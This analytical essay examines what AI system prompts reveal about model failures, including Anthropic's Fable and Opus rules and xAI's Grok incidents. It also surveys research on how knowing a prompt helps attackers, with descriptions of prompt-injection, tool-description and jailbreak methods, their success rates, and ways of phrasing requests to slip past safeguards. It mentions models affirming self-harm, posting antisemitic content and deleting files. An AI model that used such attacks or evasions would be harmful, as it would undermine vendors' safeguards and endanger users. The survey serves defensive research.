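A much more serious case is self-harm. Fable 5.1's prompt forbids the model to tell people that self-harm works or helps them, even if they say so themselves. Anthropic's prompt for Fable 5 had no such rule in June. Breunig assumes that Anthropic also trains its models against this, but he thinks that training conflicts with their trained tendency to please the user. Given the problems Anthropic reported for Fable 5, a real failure probably led to the rule, but the company's summary is too general to show that the model had affirmed self-harm.

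Some rules cover cases where it is debatable whether the model made an error. A passage added to Opus 4.7's prompt in April 2026 lets the model decline to give a yes-or-no answer about a contested issue or public figure. Willison describes a popular trick in which a user forces the model to give a one-word answer and posts a screenshot. The model is only following the user's instructions, and almost any one-word answer would look bad to somebody. Training the model to know more facts wouldn't change that. The passage was still in Opus 5's prompt in November.

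The same April prompt requires Opus 4.7 to run a tool search before saying it lacks a tool, such as access to the user's calendar. Willison took this as a sign that the chat product now had a tool search, as Claude Code does. A model that can't see a calendar tool will naturally report that it has none. The rule therefore makes up for a decision about the scaffold rather than for any confusion in Opus 4.7 about its own abilities.

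### The song-lyrics rule

The long rule against song lyrics in Fable 5.1's published prompt also covers poems and passages from books and articles. Willison connects it with a lawsuit, reported days earlier, by Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell against Anthropic for training on databases of song lyrics. He doubts the timing was a coincidence. On this reading, the rule reveals a legal risk, and the model may have been no more inclined to recite lyrics in September than in June.

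Anthropic seems to have banned lyrics before the news of the lawsuit, though the timing of the published ban suggests a connection. In July 2026, Analytics Vidhya's *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt* described a recovered text that required the model to keep quotations under 15 words and never reproduce lyrics. If that text is genuine, Anthropic had the rule in an unpublished part of the prompt, and in September it added a longer version to the part it publishes.

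The lawsuit also doesn't explain why Opus 5's published prompt has no lyrics rule. Anthropic could have added one when it revised that prompt on 30 October and again on 9 November. It may have put the rule in an unpublished block instead.

The wording of the Fable 5.1 rule suggests the model had made mistakes as well. The rule covers lines a user pastes in one at a time and describes as their own song. After declining once, the model has to keep declining narrower or reworded requests for the rest of the conversation. It seems more likely that people had got lyrics out of an earlier model in these ways than that a careful lawyer thought of these cases in advance. So the lawsuit could explain why Anthropic expanded the rule when it did, and past failures could explain the details.

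The rule's second half, on drawing known characters and logos, may have a simpler origin. Anthropic has no specialist image model, but Willison suggests that Fable may have become good enough at drawing with code to need such a rule.

### When the prompt causes the failure

A prompt can also create problems, for instance when the model follows a rule more literally than the vendor intended. Fable 5's prompt allowed lists only if the user asked for one or the content needed it, and it banned bullet points from reports and explanations unless the user requested a list. Breunig complains that Fable 5 and Opus 5 write bulleted lists without the bullets, packing curt points into dense paragraphs. He partly blames the rule, which he says gave no reason. Fable 5.1's prompt allows lists wherever they help, and explains that formatting can feel too formal in a personal conversation.

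This explanation works for Fable 5 but not for Opus 5, whose published prompt already had the looser rule on 24 July. If both models write in the same cramped style but only one had the strict rule, the style probably comes largely from training.

Breunig makes a similar suggestion about web searches. The recovered prompt for Fable 5 set a quota of one tool call for a single fact, three to five for a medium task, and five to ten for deeper research. The recovered prompt for Fable 5.1 replaces the quota with one sentence telling the model to use as many calls as a good answer needs and no more. Breunig thinks the older model may have followed the numbers too literally, but he also mentions better judgement and extra training as possible reasons for the change.

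Newer models may do worse with detailed instructions. Breunig cites the writer Mike Taylor, who got terrible slides from Fable with an existing set of PowerPoint instructions and much better ones after deleting a good part of the instructions. Willison has also noted that long lists of prohibitions can lower the quality of the latest models' work. Neither account includes measurements.

Conflicting demands are another possible source of trouble. Patsakis and colleagues searched their 407 files for pairs of instructions that pull in opposite directions.

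| Both kinds of instruction in one file | Files | Share of 407 |
|---|---|---|
| Be brief, and be thorough or write at length | 286 | 70% |
| Don't use lists, and do use lists, tables or similar formatting | 116 | 29% |
| Ask clarifying questions, and don't ask them | 85 | 21% |
| Follow a safety policy, and allow unrestricted content | 15 | 4% |

The researchers point out that these matches don't prove a contradiction, because the two instructions may apply to different situations. Opus 5's prompt, for example, calls for short answers but allows an in-depth explanation if the user asks for one. A search for brevity and thoroughness could easily flag this pair, even though the model can follow both instructions. To find contradictions, someone would have to read each pair and ask whether both instructions could apply to the same request.

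Prompts can also break their own rules. A prompt for Opus 5 bans dashes around asides but uses dashes throughout, and Fable 5.1's prompt bans "genuinely" but uses the word in its advice on responding to users who have had bad experiences with crisis services. Models pick up phrasing from their prompts, as the skateboarding axolotl example shows, but nobody seems to have measured whether these slips matter.

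Prompts can also go out of date. Patsakis and colleagues counted details that could expire, such as dates, web addresses, version numbers and model names. A recovered prompt for Cowork had the most, with 922 in 34,900 words. Of these, 753 were mentions of just 15 model names. Even 15 names leave plenty of room for error, because the vendor has to check each one when it releases or withdraws a model. The count doesn't show that any of the names was wrong at the time.

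Anthropic's published prompts offer better examples. In November, Opus 5's prompt still described the system that redirects some Fable questions to Opus 5 as "very recent", although the phrase had been there since July. Fable 5.1's lyrics rule permits works first published before 1929. That was the correct cut-off for the US public domain in 2024, but by 2026 it had moved to 1931, because works of that age enter the public domain after 95 years. Anthropic may have picked a cautious date, or somebody may have copied it from an older text.

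### How much does a rule prove?

A rule in a system prompt shows that someone at the vendor was concerned about something, but not how often the model got it wrong. Between July and October, Anthropic added instructions on children's medicine to Opus 5's prompt, including one not to give a dose from memory. Anthropic could have written the same rule because the model gave a parent the wrong dose, because it did badly in a test, or because a doctor advised the company to be careful.

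Vendors also have good reason to write rules for rare errors. If a product handles a million conversations a day and makes a certain mistake in one out of 100,000, it makes that mistake ten times a day. If the mistake involves self-harm, that would easily justify a sentence in the prompt, even though a researcher who tested the model 1,000 times would probably never see the mistake.

Deletions are just as ambiguous. Fable 5.1's prompt lacks a paragraph from Fable 5's against encouraging users to rely on Claude or keep talking to it. Under the hotfix hypothesis, training might have made the paragraph unnecessary. Breunig instead proposes that it was removed because it made conversations end abruptly or, at worst, because people were using the product less. The newer prompt still has a rule against asking users to stay when they are ready to leave, so the change is smaller than it looks.

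Comparing the model's behaviour with and without a rule would show much more. The possible results are easiest to see with invented numbers, for how often a model's answers contain the word "honestly":

| Without the rule | With the rule | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | The model has the habit, and the rule suppresses it |
| 20% | 19% | The model has the habit, and the rule barely helps |
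| 1% | 1% | The rule is a precaution or a leftover |
| 1% | 5% | The rule puts the word in the model's mind and makes things worse |

The prompt would contain the same sentence in all four cases.

Anthropic published one test of this kind in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, its investigation of complaints from the spring of 2026 that the coding agent had got worse. One cause was a rule that Anthropic added to the Claude Code prompt on 16 April because Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy. The rule limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm.

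After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did (a method called ablation) and used a wider set of evaluations. In one evaluation, the word limit was associated with a 3% drop in performance for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the limit on 20 April. InfoQ (2026) reports a Reddit user's claim that the limit was still in the prompt after the announced withdrawal, but it's unclear which version that user examined.

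The result is useful but limited. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or give the number of tasks, and when a company runs many evaluations, one may drop by chance. Two models showed the same drop, which makes chance less likely. More importantly, the test measured the rule's side effect on coding, not how wordy the models were with and without the limit, which we would need to know to judge the original fault.

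The episode also shows how a rule can mislead readers about a model. Anthropic wrote the limit to deal with Opus 4.7's wordiness, but the limit also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anyone who extracted the prompt from Sonnet 4.6 could have concluded that Sonnet was wordy too. Anthropic now plans to apply such changes only to the model they are meant for, and to test every edit to the Claude Code prompt on each model separately. If it does, its rules will be better evidence about the models they apply to.

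Other tests have compared a whole prompt with no prompt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that, without the chat prompt, the model responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. As with Opus 5, the safety instructions on claude.ai improved its responses to single requests and in longer conversations. This is direct evidence that the model had a weakness and that the prompt helped, but it doesn't show which of the many instructions made the difference. Patsakis and colleagues worked only with texts and leave open whether differences between prompts change how deployed models behave.

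The goblin rule would be easy to test. OpenAI's explanation includes a command that starts Codex without the goblin lines. A researcher could give both versions the same few hundred tasks and count how often each mentions goblins. OpenAI published how common these mentions were in ChatGPT, but not how much the rule reduced them in Codex.

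## How much does knowing the prompt help an attacker?

Reading a product's system prompt can make some attacks much more likely to succeed. In the most direct experiment so far, an automated attack on five simulated coding agents worked 20% of the time without access to the agents' prompts and 70% of the time with it. But the gain was 10 percentage points for one agent and 87 for another, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on currently deployed models.

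### What an attacker could learn

A system prompt specifies which tools the model has, when it may make an exception and whose text it should trust. The model needs this information to do its job, but an attacker could use it to plan. Suppose the prompt for a company's email assistant names a tool for forwarding messages and lists when the model may use it without asking. An attacker who has read the prompt knows which condition to satisfy before making any attempt, while one who hasn't must find out by trial whether the assistant can forward email at all and what would stop it.

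Knowing the prompt could help an attacker find a weakness in fewer attempts, even if the weakness could be found without it. Fewer attempts could save the attacker money and give the vendor less chance to notice.

In *Just Ask*, Zheng and colleagues call prompt extraction the "reconnaissance stage" of a larger attack. They write that someone who learns that a model gives detailed answers in an "educational context" can build a jailbreak that provides that context. This is plausible, but the paper's main experiments stop once the agent has recovered a prompt, so they don't show how much the prompt would help in an attack.

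A leaked prompt could contribute to four kinds of harm: better-aimed jailbreaks, better-aimed prompt injection, theft of credentials, and copying of the product.

For a jailbreak, the prompt may show which requests the vendor allows. A reader of Claude Code's security policy, for example, learns that authorisation matters, which a model often can't verify. For prompt injection, the useful parts of the prompt are the tool names, the approval rules and the list of trusted sources.

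The simplest harm is credential theft, because anyone who reads a password in the prompt can use it. *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins et al., 2024) collected over 563,000 attacks from an online game in which each player wrote a prompt telling a model to grant access only to someone who entered a secret code. Attackers couldn't see the prompt, but it often contained the code, which encouraged them to extract the text first and then enter the code. Other players got in without the code by getting the model to override its instructions. Some of their attacks worked on several accounts whose prompts they had never seen.

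Copying a prompt hurts the vendor's business more than its users, and the damage is greater when the prompt makes up more of the product. A custom GPT may consist of little more than its instructions and a few uploaded files, so a rival who has the instructions has most of the product. A rival with Claude Code's prompt would still have to write the software around the model.

Measuring how much knowing the system prompt helps an attacker with jailbreaks and prompt injection requires experiments, whereas the benefit of having a stolen password or a copied text is obvious.

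### Knowing a name

Two studies have tested how much it helps an attacker to know only the names of the user and the model. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *AgentDojo*, a test environment in which an agent handles email, banking, travel bookings and workplace chat while some of the material it reads contains injected instructions. They compared versions of one attack on GPT-4o that differed only in how the injected text addressed the model and how it was signed. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with a banking agent and an attacker trying to get the customer's personal data sent out by email.

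| Names in the injected text | Attack success, Debenedetti and colleagues | Attack success, Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 12.7% |
| Correct user | 46.1% | 15.8% |
| Correct model | 44.8% | 14.3% |
| Both correct | 47.7% | 16.8% |
| Wrong user | 23.2% | 11.1% |
| Wrong model | 23.7% | 11.1% |

Knowing both names raised the success rate by 1.9 points in the 2024 study and by 4.1 points in the 2025 study. Both gains are small enough to be chance. AgentDojo, the 2024 study, has 629 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, so 1.9 points is 12 more successes, and each success rate has a sampling error of about 4 points either way. The 2025 study's main banking experiment combined 16 tasks with four versions of the attack. If the comparison of names used the same 64 combinations, 4.1 points is two or three more successes.

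Wrong names cut the success rate by half in AgentDojo but by only 1.6 points in the banking study. An attacker who isn't sure can leave the names out and lose nothing. The AgentDojo result suggests that false details about a target can be worse than none, which would be a risk for anyone working from an invented prompt.

Knowing these names is a weak proxy for knowing the whole prompt. The model's name is often public, and an attacker can't learn from either name what the agent can do or what it must ask permission for. Both studies also used a fixed attack text with blanks for the names, so the attacker couldn't redesign it around what they knew. And AgentDojo already gave the attacker some of what a prompt would reveal, because it placed the injected text where the agent would read it and set goals that the agent's tools could carry out. The studies therefore show that adding names to a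 ready-made attack does little, but a whole prompt could still help someone who is designing an attack.

### Attacks with and without the prompt

In at least two experiments, attackers had the whole prompt in one condition and did not have it in another. The larger is in *QueryIPI*, which tests malicious tool descriptions on simulated versions of five coding agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4. The attack assumes that the victim's agent already has the malicious tool connected. An attacking model writes a tool description meant to make the agent run a harmful command whatever the user asks for, then revises it based on the agent's response, for up to 20 rounds.

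The researchers ran this attack with the agent's full prompt, with no prompt, and with a related prompt from a public collection. The related prompts stood in for the outdated copies an attacker might find online.

| Simulated agent | No prompt | Related public prompt | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 6% | 80% | 93% |
| Copilot | 34% | 85% | 70% |
| Cline | 61% | 79% | 71% |
| Trae | 1% | 76% | 73% |
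| Windsurf | 0% | 35% | 43% |
| Average | 20% | 71% | 70% |

The related prompts were as useful on average as the full ones, so an attacker only needs a text that is close enough.

Each percentage comes from 100 trials, in which the researchers paired each of ten harmful commands with ten user requests. The ten trials for a command appear to share one tool description, so the results are less certain than they would be with 100 independent trials. The 15-point difference between the two prompts for Copilot could well be noise, but the difference between 6% and 93% for Cursor is too large to be noise.

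A skilled attacker may be able to do better than the no-prompt figure. An older attack with handwritten descriptions averaged 50% on the same five agents, but its inventors had extracted the agents' prompts, so that figure doesn't show what attackers can do without them.

The experiment probably understates the value of the prompt, because even in the no-prompt condition, the attacking model practised on a simulated agent that the researchers had built from the real agent's prompt. An outsider without the prompt couldn't build that simulation and would have to practise on the real product, where the vendor might notice. The comparison therefore measures only the benefit of reading the prompt, not of using it to build a private copy of the target.

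The researchers also tried their strongest attack on the five real products. Average success fell from 87% in simulation to 50%, which they attribute to the vendors' own defences and to differences between the simulated and real agents. They didn't run a no-prompt version of the attack on the real products, so it's unknown how much of that 50% depended on the prompts.

An older experiment supports the same conclusion. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking GPT-4V via Self-Adversarial Attacks with System Prompts*, attacked GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images but refused to identify real people in photographs. They extracted its system prompt, then had GPT-4 look for weaknesses in the text and write a jailbreak based on them. GPT-4 produced a working jailbreak within two rounds in 27% of attempts with access to the system prompt and in none without it.

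The zero is more convincing the more attempts it is based on, but the paper doesn't give that number. If the true rate without the prompt were also 27%, ten attempts would all fail only 4% of the time (0.73¹⁰), so even a fairly small experiment would be informative. The 27% is itself uncertain, because another part of the paper gives 39% for what seems to be the same measure.

The paper's main result is a 99% success rate, which the researchers reached by improving the jailbreaks by hand with several known techniques. Two of these techniques failed completely without the material from the prompt. The researchers didn't test the full set without that material, so it is unknown how much of the 99% came from knowing the prompt.

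In both experiments, the people who designed the attack also measured how much the prompt contributed to it. Neither experiment used a model released in 2026.

### Practising under a different prompt

An attacker who doesn't have the prompt can often practise on the same model through an API. How much this helps depends on whether a jailbreak developed under one system prompt still works under another.

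*Is the System Message Really Important for Jailbreaks in Large Language Models?* (2024) tested this on seven models, including GPT-3.5 and several versions of Llama 2. For each model, the researchers generated 300 successful jailbreaks with no system prompt, 300 with a short one and 300 with a long one. They then tried each set in the two conditions it wasn't made for. The results for GPT-3.5 were as follows:

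| Developed with | Tried with no prompt | Tried with the short prompt | Tried with the long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | – | 17% | 14% |
| Short prompt | 81% | – | 38% |
| Long prompt | 91% | 84% | – |

Only about one in seven jailbreaks that worked on the bare model also worked against the long prompt, so practising on the bare model was poor preparation. An attacker who had the long prompt could have practised on the real target. But attackers didn't always need the exact text, because jailbreaks made for the long prompt did well in both of the other conditions. Jailbreaks may carry over if the attacker practises against a prompt at least as hard to beat as the real one.

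The pattern varied between models. On the smaller Llama 2 chat model, only 7% of the jailbreaks made without a system prompt worked against the long prompt, and those made for the long prompt worked only about a third of the time under the other conditions. On the two Vicuna models, at least 81% of the jailbreaks made under any one condition worked under each of the others. System prompts protected those models so little that knowing them would hardly have helped an attacker.

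Success rates also changed significantly on every model except Vicuna when the researchers replaced the system prompts with synonymous sentences of almost the same length. This is compatible with the *QueryIPI* result that a related prompt is good enough, because the 2024 study replayed fixed texts, while the *QueryIPI* attacker used the related prompt to write a new text and tested it on the target.

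All seven models date from 2023. No one seems to have tested exactly this question on current models, whose prompts can run to thousands of words.

### More knowledge or more attempts?

An attacker who lacks the prompt may be able to make up for it by trying more often. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the attacker needs 35 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. If reading the prompt raises the chance to 6% per attempt, they need only 12. This difference matters little to someone who can make thousands of attempts unnoticed, but much more if the vendor closes accounts after a few suspicious messages.

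In recent tests, attacks succeeded far more often when they could be revised and repeated. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven AI agents on 1,024 tasks in which a web page contained an injected instruction. The original injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks, depending on the agent. The researchers then allowed up to 64 attempts per task, with the injected text revised based on what the agent did. Success rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five.

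Success also depended on what the attack had to do. After revision, attacks that only had to change Sonnet 5's answer succeeded 41% of the time, compared with 8% for those that had to change something in an application.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found a similar effect with far more attempts. Against Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model in the study, 13% of attacks succeeded when the attacker could send at most 150 queries, and 34% succeeded at the highest query limit.

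The same study gave attacking models a database of attack strategies, which helped a weaker attacker more than a stronger one. Knowing the target's prompt might also help weaker attackers most. But a strong model may be able to work out general strategies for itself, while it can't learn the name of a hidden tool or the terms of an exception without reading the prompt or testing the product.

These results don't show whether an attacker would gain more from knowing the prompt or from making more attempts, because *BrowseSafe++* and the swarm study varied the number of attempts, while *QueryIPI* held it fixed and varied the attacker's knowledge. A better experiment would vary both and count how many additional attempts an attacker without the prompt needs to do as well as one who has it. Keeping the prompt private would achieve very little if the difference were ten attempts, but if it were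 10,000, the vendor would have a good chance of noticing the attack before it succeeded.

An attacker can also use some attempts to extract the prompt. If extraction takes only a few messages, keeping the prompt secret lengthens the attack by only those messages.

### The Claude Code source leak

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code. According to *VibeGuard* (Xie, 2026), the public download included a 59.8 MB source map, a file that programmers use to trace a finished program's compressed code back to what they originally wrote. The file exposed about 512,000 lines of code. Xie attributes the leak to a mistake in the rules for which files go into the download. Existing security scanners, which look for things like programming errors and passwords, didn't cover this kind of mistake.

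The leak is a poor test of how much knowing a system prompt helps an attacker, because outsiders had already obtained Claude Code's prompts, both by inspecting the program and by extraction. The leak added a readable version of the code around the model, including the permission checks.

Researchers had also found serious flaws in Claude Code before its source leaked, so the leak can't have contributed to those discoveries. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes two vulnerabilities that Check Point Research, a security company's research team, disclosed in February. Both let a malicious code project take effect before the user had decided whether to trust it. Anthropic fixed both.

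Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a contest that pays security researchers for working attacks, introduced a category for coding agents, with Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor as targets. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in all three. One contestant won $40,000 for an attack on Codex, and two entries succeeded against Cursor. Several attempts on Claude Code and Codex used flaws that the vendors already knew about.

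Codex is open source, Claude Code's source had leaked, and Cursor is closed, yet contestants broke into all three. Attackers evidently don't need leaked source code to find flaws in this kind of product. The contest can't show whether readable code helps them find flaws faster, because the three products differ in many other ways and probably received different amounts of attention. It also provides little evidence about prompts, since the rules excluded jailbreaks and model outputs that didn't cross a security boundary.

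The leak may still have helped somebody attack Claude Code. To show that it led to a particular discovery, we would want either a statement from the finder that they used the leaked source, or a flaw that is easy to see in that source and very hard to find in the compressed program. A rise in reported flaws would be weaker evidence, because the leak made Claude Code famous among security researchers and probably led more of them to start looking for flaws, including some who never opened the leaked files.

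### Which parts of a prompt are most sensitive?

Serpa and colleagues note that a leaked prompt can be harmless in itself, and that its value to an attacker comes from the privileged information it contains. Some parts of a prompt contain much more of this information than others. The table ranks the parts roughly from most to least sensitive.

| Contents | What a reader gains | What can limit the damage |
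|---|---|---|
| Passwords and keys | Direct access to another system | Storing them where the model can't read them |
| Conditions that trigger a safeguard | A way to stay outside the conditions | A safeguard that judges the whole request |
| Exceptions to a refusal | The claim that unlocks an answer | Checking the claim outside the model |
| Trusted sources and order of precedence | A good place to put an instruction | Limits on what the agent can do after reading it |
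| Tool names and parameters | A list of what the agent can do | Permission checks in code |
| Tone, formatting and identity | Very little | Nothing needed |

This order is a matter of judgement, because the experiments gave attackers whole prompts. In the *QueryIPI* test, the attacking model used the prompt to identify the relevant tools and to work out which rule had blocked an attempt. Either use could account for most of the gain. Researchers could find out by giving some attackers only the tool definitions and others only the safety rules. If the tool definitions matter most, a vendor that publishes its rules of conduct but not its tool text, as Anthropic does for its chat product, is withholding the part that helps attackers most.

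Rules about safeguards deserve particular care because, if the prompt lists the exact conditions for sending a question to a classifier or a more cautious model, a reader can phrase a question so that it never reaches the safeguard. Zheng and colleagues report that the prompts they recovered from working products included rules against jailbreaks and the scope of content filters. Knowing only that a safeguard exists is much less useful. Someone who has read in Opus 5's prompt that Anthropic reroutes some Fable 5 questions still has to find out which ones.

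A common reply is that a control that fails as soon as someone reads it was already weak. Cryptographers have followed this principle since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The reply is right about passwords in prompts and about any limit that only the model enforces.

This argument is less convincing for safeguards that work only some of the time, which includes every classifier and every trained refusal. If a bank reviews all transfers above $10,000 for fraud, a thief who knows the limit will send $9,900. Publishing the limit would make the review less effective, but that doesn't mean the review was badly designed. An AI vendor could reasonably want to keep a similar threshold secret, though software on its own servers would be a better place for it than the prompt.

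## How does knowing the prompt help defenders?

Knowing the prompt helps defenders most after something has gone wrong, when they need to find the cause and check the fix. It has been less useful for finding faults, because users noticed most of the well-known failures from a product's behaviour. There is only one well-documented case of a vendor removing an instruction because outsiders had learned what it was.

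### Four kinds of defender

The vendor's staff already have the system prompt, so they can delete a line, run the product again and see whether a fault goes away. Testing an unchanged product shows only that the fault exists. But even with access to the prompt, staff may not know what it currently contains. Three times in 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok ran on instructions that the company said it hadn't authorised or hadn't meant to use.

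Outside researchers and auditors normally see only a chatbot's answers. If it gives a slanted answer about an election, the cause could be its training, its prompt or the web pages it searched. If they have the prompt, they can look for an instruction that would explain the slant. If the vendor also offers the model without the prompt through an API, they can run it with and without that instruction and compare the answers.

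A business customer can read only its own part of the system prompt. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position is Power* that this makes bias hard to trace. If a bank's assistant treats some group unfairly, for example, the bank can't tell whether its own text, the vendor's text or the combination caused it.

Users mostly want to know why a product behaves as it does and whether it has changed. If a coding agent suddenly starts explaining less, a user can test it at length without learning whether the vendor edited an instruction. She could find out quickly from a dated copy of the prompt.

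### The Grok incidents

Grok's failures in 2025 are the best cases for comparing what outsiders learned from its behaviour with what they learned from its prompt.

| Incident in 2025 | What gave it away | Could outsiders read the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| February: Grok ignored sources critical of Elon Musk and Donald Trump | Grok disclosed the instruction when users asked | Yes, from Grok's own account |
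| May: "white genocide" in unrelated answers | The answers | No, xAI never released the altered prompt |
| 8 July: antisemitic posts | The answers | Not beforehand, but xAI quoted the lines later |
| July: Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions | Its searches | No, the prompt had no such instruction |

On 14 May, Grok began to answer questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks about South Africa. According to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, users noticed the fault in its answers. The next day, xAI said that an unauthorised edit to the system prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, the company promised that once the prompts were on GitHub, the public could "give feedback to every prompt change". It also promised to stop employees from editing the prompt without review.

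xAI published the repaired prompt, but the altered one is still missing, and there are two different accounts of it. Breunig's newsletter, *Explaining System Prompts & Recent Writing* (2025), describes a bungled hotfix meant to influence answers about "white genocide", in which case an employee's clumsy edit spread further than intended. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that Grok's replies to users described instructions to accept the claim as real and to work it into answers to unrelated questions. That would have been a deliberate attempt to push the claim to everyone. A model's description of its own prompt can't establish which account is right, though the altered text probably would.

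The missing text also hindered research. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, tested a method for detecting political steering. Because xAI never released the altered prompt, they could not test the method on that real example and had to write a biased version of a Grok prompt themselves.

The July explanation was much more detailed. Grok had praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on 8 July. In the statement reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said that an update to other code had brought retired instructions back into use for 16 hours, starting at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. Staff experimented with removing lines and blamed three of the instructions. One described Grok as unafraid to offend politically correct people, another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering,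 and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines made Grok reinforce any hate speech already in a thread.

Outsiders couldn't have run the same experiment with the public prompts, because the first of these lines was missing from the prompts' history, as Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. The published prompt therefore didn't match the one in use during the incident. xAI published the new prompt afterward, but released only the lines of the old one that it blamed for the incident.

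Reading the public prompt did give some warning. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes an instruction, published by xAI over the 4 July weekend, that told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The Verge reported it on 7 July, a day before the antisemitic posts peaked. However, xAI concluded from its experiments that other lines were to blame. The timing fits that account, since the published instruction had been in place since the weekend and the worst posts came within hours of the update that added the other lines. The two sets of instructions may also have worked together. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that xAI removed the permission to be politically incorrect from Grok 3's prompt after the posts, but that Grok 4's prompt allowed such statements if they were well supported.

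The fourth incident shows that the cause of a fault can lie outside the prompt. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion on a contested subject, it searched for what Musk had said. Its official prompt instructed it to look for sources representing all sides and didn't mention Musk's views. Willison attributed this to the model having information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI.

xAI confirmed the behaviour on 15 July and changed the prompt, and this time outsiders could read the edits. Willison linked to the dated changes on GitHub. One new line tells Grok to rely on its independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another tells it not to search the web when a question is about its own identity, because a search for its surname had turned up a meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler". xAI later added the words "even when asked"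 to the second instruction, which suggests that the first version had left a gap. Users could have found the original fault without the prompt, but they needed the prompt to see how xAI had tried to fix it.

### Keeping a dated record

A single copy of a prompt only helps a little in explaining why a model's behaviour changed. Defenders also need the previous copy and the date of the edit, and two programmers have built tools that provide both for Claude.

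Once a day, Willison's tool copies the chat prompts that Anthropic publishes into a GitHub repository. Each model family, such as Opus or Haiku, has one file, and the tool gives every version of that file the date of the original prompt. GitHub then marks what was added and deleted between versions. Each individual model also has its own file, which shows edits made without a new model name. Haiku 4.5, for example, came out on 15 October 2025 and got a new prompt on 18 January 2026. Without this record, anyone who compared its answers in December and February might have thought that the model itself had changed.

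Willison has GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, summarise each change. He chose it partly because he didn't trust Claude to summarise its own prompts, since the prompts might influence Claude's opinion of them. The summaries save time but can mislead. For example, Luna reported that Fable 5.1's prompt had dropped rules against encouraging dependency, but someone who read only that summary wouldn't learn that a related rule had survived.

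The complete history also lets Willison check whether part of a prompt is new. Fable 5.1's prompt lists three outside harm-reduction websites for people who ask about illegal drugs. He ran a script over every earlier Claude prompt on record and found that none included a web address outside Anthropic's own sites.

Zechner's cchistory does the same for Claude Code. It removes the check that stops outdated versions from running, gives each version the message "hello" and saves what the program sends to Anthropic, including any text added to the user's message. Because the test message is always the same, most differences between two saved files come from changes to the program.

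Between versions 1.0.0 and 1.0.67, Zechner found that Anthropic had:

- removed an instruction to clean up temporary files, which he supposes had led Claude to delete things it shouldn't have
- replaced a broad ban on code that might be malicious with a rule permitting only defensive security work
- stopped requiring the agent to explain complicated shell commands before running them
- told the agent always to use its built-in search tool instead of the command-line one

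The last change mattered to Zechner because a customised command on his machine kept breaking Claude's searches. The searches worked much better after the change, but he had also fixed the command, so the new instruction may not account for all of the improvement.

A record like this can also rule out the prompt as the cause of a behaviour. When Claude Code kept refusing to change the licence on Zechner's code, he suspected a control on Anthropic's servers, though training could produce the same refusal. A user who finds no relevant instruction in the prompt knows to consider other causes like these.

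### Checking a prompt for contradictions

Defenders can find some faults by reading the prompt, without running the model. In *Arbiter*, Mason divided Claude Code's prompt into 56 blocks and compared them in pairs, looking for instructions that conflict, repeat each other or leave their priority unclear. He found 21 problems. The four he rated critical involved the agent's to-do list. One part of the prompt required the agent to always use it, while the instructions for saving and submitting code forbade it.

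Ordinary testing can easily miss such a conflict, because a model given two incompatible instructions follows one of them without reporting an error, and may follow the other next time. Mason estimates that fixed rules could have caught 20 of the 21 problems without a language model.

He also asked ten language models in turn to read the prompt and note anything interesting, and used fewer models on the prompts for Codex and Gemini CLI. They produced 152 findings for $0.27, not counting one model he used through a subscription. A finding isn't necessarily a fault, and Mason acknowledges in an October 2026 correction that he kept no record of human verdicts on individual findings. He also told each model not to repeat what earlier ones had found, so the models couldn't confirm one another's work. The totals don't show which prompt is worst, because Claude Code had 116 findings from ten readings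 and Codex had 15 from two, and much of that gap comes from the number of readings.

The next step is to test whether a suspicious passage matters. *Imperative Interference* (2026) classifies 22 of the same 56 blocks as removable without breaking the tools or the security policy. Outsiders can delete one of these blocks from their own copy and measure what changes, much as xAI did with Grok. The other 34 are harder to study this way because removing them would break the tools or the security policy.

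### Auditing for bias

*Position is Power* tested whether models describe people differently depending on whether the system prompt or the user states the user's identity. Neumann and colleagues used six models from 2024, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and 50 labels for groups of people, such as "socialist", "Hindu" or "union leader". Each model described all 50 groups to users identified by each of the 50 labels, and a program scored how negative the descriptions were.

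The researchers measured bias as the gap between the most and least negative descriptions of the same group. If a model describes centrists to 50 audiences and the scores run from 0.1 to 0.7, the gap is 0.6. They averaged the gaps over all 50 groups, then subtracted the user condition's average from the system prompt condition's average.

| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
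| OpenAI | −0.003 | 0.127 |
| Anthropic | 0.227 | 0.335 |
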